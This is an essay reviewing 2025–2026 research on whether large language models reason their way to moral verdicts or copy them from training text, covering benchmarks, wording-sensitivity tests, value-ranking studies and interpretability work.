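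In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. It would do this without any competence in mathematics. But a pupil can pick up the same false belief from a classmate and still be able to do long division. Both might say that 6 divided by ½ is 3, so that mistake wouldn't distinguish them. A better test would be a long calculation that most people get wrong, because the pupil might get it right, whereas the system would give the common wrong answer.

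It seems the same allowance should apply to models, up to a point. But people can draw on their own experience of being hurt or let down as well as on other people's opinions, while a model trained on text has only descriptions of such experience. That may make it harder for a model to detect that a moral judgment it copied is wrong. However, people also correct their moral views by arguing with each other, and the training text contains a great deal of that argument.

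*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This is a good reason not to treat a model as a moral agent, but it doesn't settle whether the model reaches its verdicts by reasoning, since a judge who cared about neither party could still apply the law correctly.

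### The facsimile problem

The most important difference is that a good answer is weaker evidence of reasoning in a model than in a person. When a person handles an unfamiliar moral problem well, we assume they worked it out, because they are unlikely to have read the answer. A model's training data, however, may include the problem, the answer and several commentaries on both.

It is difficult to tell from a model's answers whether it is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, addressed this difficulty, called the facsimile problem, in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* illustrates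 the difference with a student who gets an exam answer right by copying a classmate.

Haas and colleagues propose tests that would make copying harder. One test uses invented cases that rarely appear in training data. In their example, a man donates sperm to help his son have a child, which makes the son both the child's father and its genetic half-brother. The case superficially resembles incest but raises different moral considerations. A model that treats the two alike may be reacting to an association with something forbidden.

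A model can't have memorised a verdict on an unfamiliar case, but it could still be applying an attitude copied from people. Some people would probably find the donation disgusting too, so a model that condemned it might be imitating them. Approval would be better evidence of reasoning, particularly if the model could explain which objections to incest no longer apply.

Another proposal is to change one detail of a moral question at a time. Some changes should affect the model's answer, such as the age of the person affected or the cost of a mistake. Others shouldn't, such as whether someone deceives another person on a Monday or a Tuesday. That example comes from UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's employer. Researchers should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

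Even these tests leave a problem that Haas and colleagues call pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, so testers can't always say which answer a competent model should give. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, avoid relying on correct answers by asking what makes an agent reasonable. They give four criteria:

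- Its verdicts fall within the range that reasonable people accept.
- It can justify them with adequate reasons.
- It treats morally similar situations consistently.
- When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

None of these criteria concerns where the agent's judgments came from, so a model that learned its morality by copying could meet them all. Some copied biases even fit the last criterion better than biases that only models have. Snoswell and colleagues value reasonable mistakes because other people can anticipate them and take precautions. Many thoughtful parents have hesitated over a vaccine, so a similar hesitation in a model would be easier to anticipate than a habit of answering "no" to two opposite questions.

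Under the second criterion, Snoswell and colleagues require a model's stated reasons to be its real ones. They surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that tested models' moral abilities. All but one examined verdicts and 33 asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts. Most of this research therefore measured performance and provides little evidence about competence.

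### When nobody points out what matters

To reason its way to a moral verdict, a model must first identify the relevant facts, but most moral tests do this for it. The test writer leaves out irrelevant details, uses words such as "steal" that signal what is wrong, and ends with a question about what to do. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models still do well without this help.

In their first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training responded to 12 dilemmas from published research. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses and judged which was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a conclusion, and spotting missing information. No model did significantly worse than people at any of these, and four did significantly better at identifying the important features.

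The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with irrelevant details and no morally loaded wording. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the important features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

The size of the change is easier to see as a probability. Kilov and colleagues gave each source of responses a score, *β*, and set the score for untrained people at 0. The probability that a judge prefers source *i* to source *j* is

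1 / [1 + exp(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*)]

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for identifying important features in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so its chance of beating the human response fell from about 53% to 41%. The second score was the largest deficit of any model, so the models that fell behind people still won a good share of the comparisons.

The human responses also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best one for each dilemma but used the first response from each model. The stories in the second experiment were new and also contained irrelevant details, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't rely on memorized dilemmas, rather than because they had trouble identifying the relevant details. Adding irrelevant details to the published dilemmas would distinguish between these explanations.

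Professional philosophers also responded to the new stories, and the judges rated their responses no higher than those of the untrained people. The best untrained responses may really have been as good. But if the judges couldn't recognise expert analysis, their ratings of the models are less informative too.

### Does listing the right considerations show reasoning?

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored models' analysis of moral dilemmas instead of their verdicts. The benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking guide written by professional philosophers. The guides for the 500 public dilemmas have 10 to 30 criteria each, such as whether the response identifies everyone affected. A separate model checks the response against each criterion. Even leading models met about 60% to 75% of the guides' requirements.

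Lazar co-wrote both of the more sceptical papers by Kilov and Snoswell, but he and Zhu argue that this result underestimates the models. A philosopher writing a guide tries to list everything a good answer might mention, while a model answering a dilemma has to follow one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own guides for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows how much of the philosophers' guides each model covered in its own guide and in its ordinary answer.

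| Model | Own marking guide | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as further evidence that models know what matters morally. But the results also show that writing a guide is a poor test of reasoning. The guide by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Mistral's ordinary answers were far worse. The task seems to measure general knowledge of what people consider morally relevant, which even a small model can learn from text.

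Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the philosophers' points here, but it had one of the highest omission rates in OMIT, and that rate was much higher when it had to state a moral principle first. The dilemmas were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can identify the considerations that bear on a choice and then give an answer that doesn't reflect them.

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers' guides seemed to contain the most unique points, 11 models produced 5,748 points found only in their guides, compared with 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. About 45% of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer presents the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as substantive moral content.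 On consequences, harm and benefit, the models and philosophers had about the same number of unique points.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of them to be more general, which raised the average score for ordinary answers from 70.9 to 89.3. This may have corrected a real fault, since the philosophers' own instructions called for general criteria. But it also meant that models were judged by criteria other models had helped write, and many of the new criteria may be easy, since two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten ones that describe good features of an answer. No people took the same test, so we can't tell from a score of 89 whether a model analyses dilemmas as well as a person does.

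A good guide is therefore weak evidence that a model derives its verdicts, since a well-informed copier could write one too. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that models give biased verdicts because they don't know what matters. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

### Do the considerations decide the answer?

If a model derives a verdict from reasons, the verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should change only when the reasons do. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models for this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They wrote five versions of each scenario with the same meaning, varied the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. In one scenario, the model works in technical support and must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly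 customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The price ranged from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

As the price rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the upgrade 96% of the time to 2%. A model that weighed the benefit to the customer against the cost would behave this way. But in at least one scenario, rewording that left the stakes unchanged shifted how often the same model chose an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

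Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for why wording affects models' choices. A model may have an underlying policy that surface wording disturbs, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. When they averaged over the wordings, models' choices usually moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, or hardly moved. The steady movement suggests some underlying sensitivity to the stakes. It doesn't show that the models reasoned their way to these choices, because they could have copied the pattern from people, who also write more harshly about overcharging a pensioner as the price goes up.

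Consistency can also be a bad sign. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details directly, even when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Unlike the girl planning her brother's party, the model kept following a rule when the reason for it no longer applied.

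*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models weigh one moral value against another. The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act that causes physical harm. If someone ranks wrongs by how bad they are, their choices must be transitive, so if they judge A worse than B and B worse than C, they must also judge A worse than C. The researchers sorted the wrongs into six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

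In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly, meaning the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only eight sets fitted one with 90% reliability. Reversing the order in which the wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

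When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, from physical harm as the worst wrong to disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had put the same two wrongs at the top and bottom. Yet for three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the separate sets. Averaging can therefore make a model appear to have a human-like set of values that its individual choices don't follow.

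This is evidence against stable weighing, with some qualifications. People also reverse their moral choices when the order changes, although their choices have been transitive when tested. A person who thinks that two wrongs can't be compared might choose inconsistently when forced to pick one, without reasoning badly. The researchers took the models' answers from the first token, with reasoning switched off, so the results concern snap judgments. Even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't prove that a model reasons, since it could have copied the ranking.

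### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for reasoning in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Yu and colleagues found directions in that activity for the same five moral foundations in each of the seven base models they examined, though the directions sometimes matched people's labels only loosely. In the weakest cases, a direction may have ranked a relevant Reddit post above a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

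Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions consist of. These programs break a model's activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. In the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B, some features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The researchers then strengthened or weakened each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the change.

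These experiments show that moral concepts inside a model can affect its output. They don't show that the model normally relies on those concepts to reach a verdict, because an artificial intervention can have effects that ordinary activity doesn't. A model can also agree with a questionnaire item about loyalty without weighing loyalty against anything else. An accurate imitator of people would need such concepts too.

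### Copied verdicts, derived verdicts and learned reasoning

A model trained to predict text might learn to reason, because it will predict the conclusion of an argument better if it can follow the argument. Training doesn't guarantee that it learns to do this. Some scholars think that all of a model's moral verdicts are copied. In IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that models don't reason morally because they produce the most plausible continuation of a prompt. His reason describes the task that models learn to perform, but leaves open how they perform it.

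The evidence that every verdict is copied is strongest for older models that answer immediately. GPT-4o mini, for instance, failed to distinguish rightfully from wrongfully convicted prisoners, which is hard to explain if it was reasoning. Copying is a weaker explanation for models that reason first. In OMIT, step-by-step reasoning made about half of the omission-biased answers consistent.

More plausibly, models copy some verdicts and derive others, which would explain why the same model can do well in one situation and badly in the next. On Libert and colleagues' measure of coherence, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical spill and 0.21 in the one about the privacy policy. A high score doesn't prove that a model derived its verdicts, but the variation shows that one good or bad result is weak evidence about a model's verdicts in general.

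Another possibility is that models learned to reason by imitation and that what they learned now works as reasoning. Human writing contains moral verdicts and also methods for reaching them, such as appealing to principles, comparing cases and looking for exceptions. A model could have copied those methods and now apply them to cases that nobody has written about, much as a pupil who learned long division from worked examples can divide new numbers. It could also have copied omission bias from the same writing, and might even use those methods to correct the bias.

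A model's moral reasoning counts as derivation if its steps determine the answer. If the model would give the same verdict regardless of its reasoning, the reasoning is an imitation. In *Principled Under Pressure*, naming the relevant moral norm accounted for part of OLMo 3's improvement, which suggests that the reasoning isn't always an imitation.
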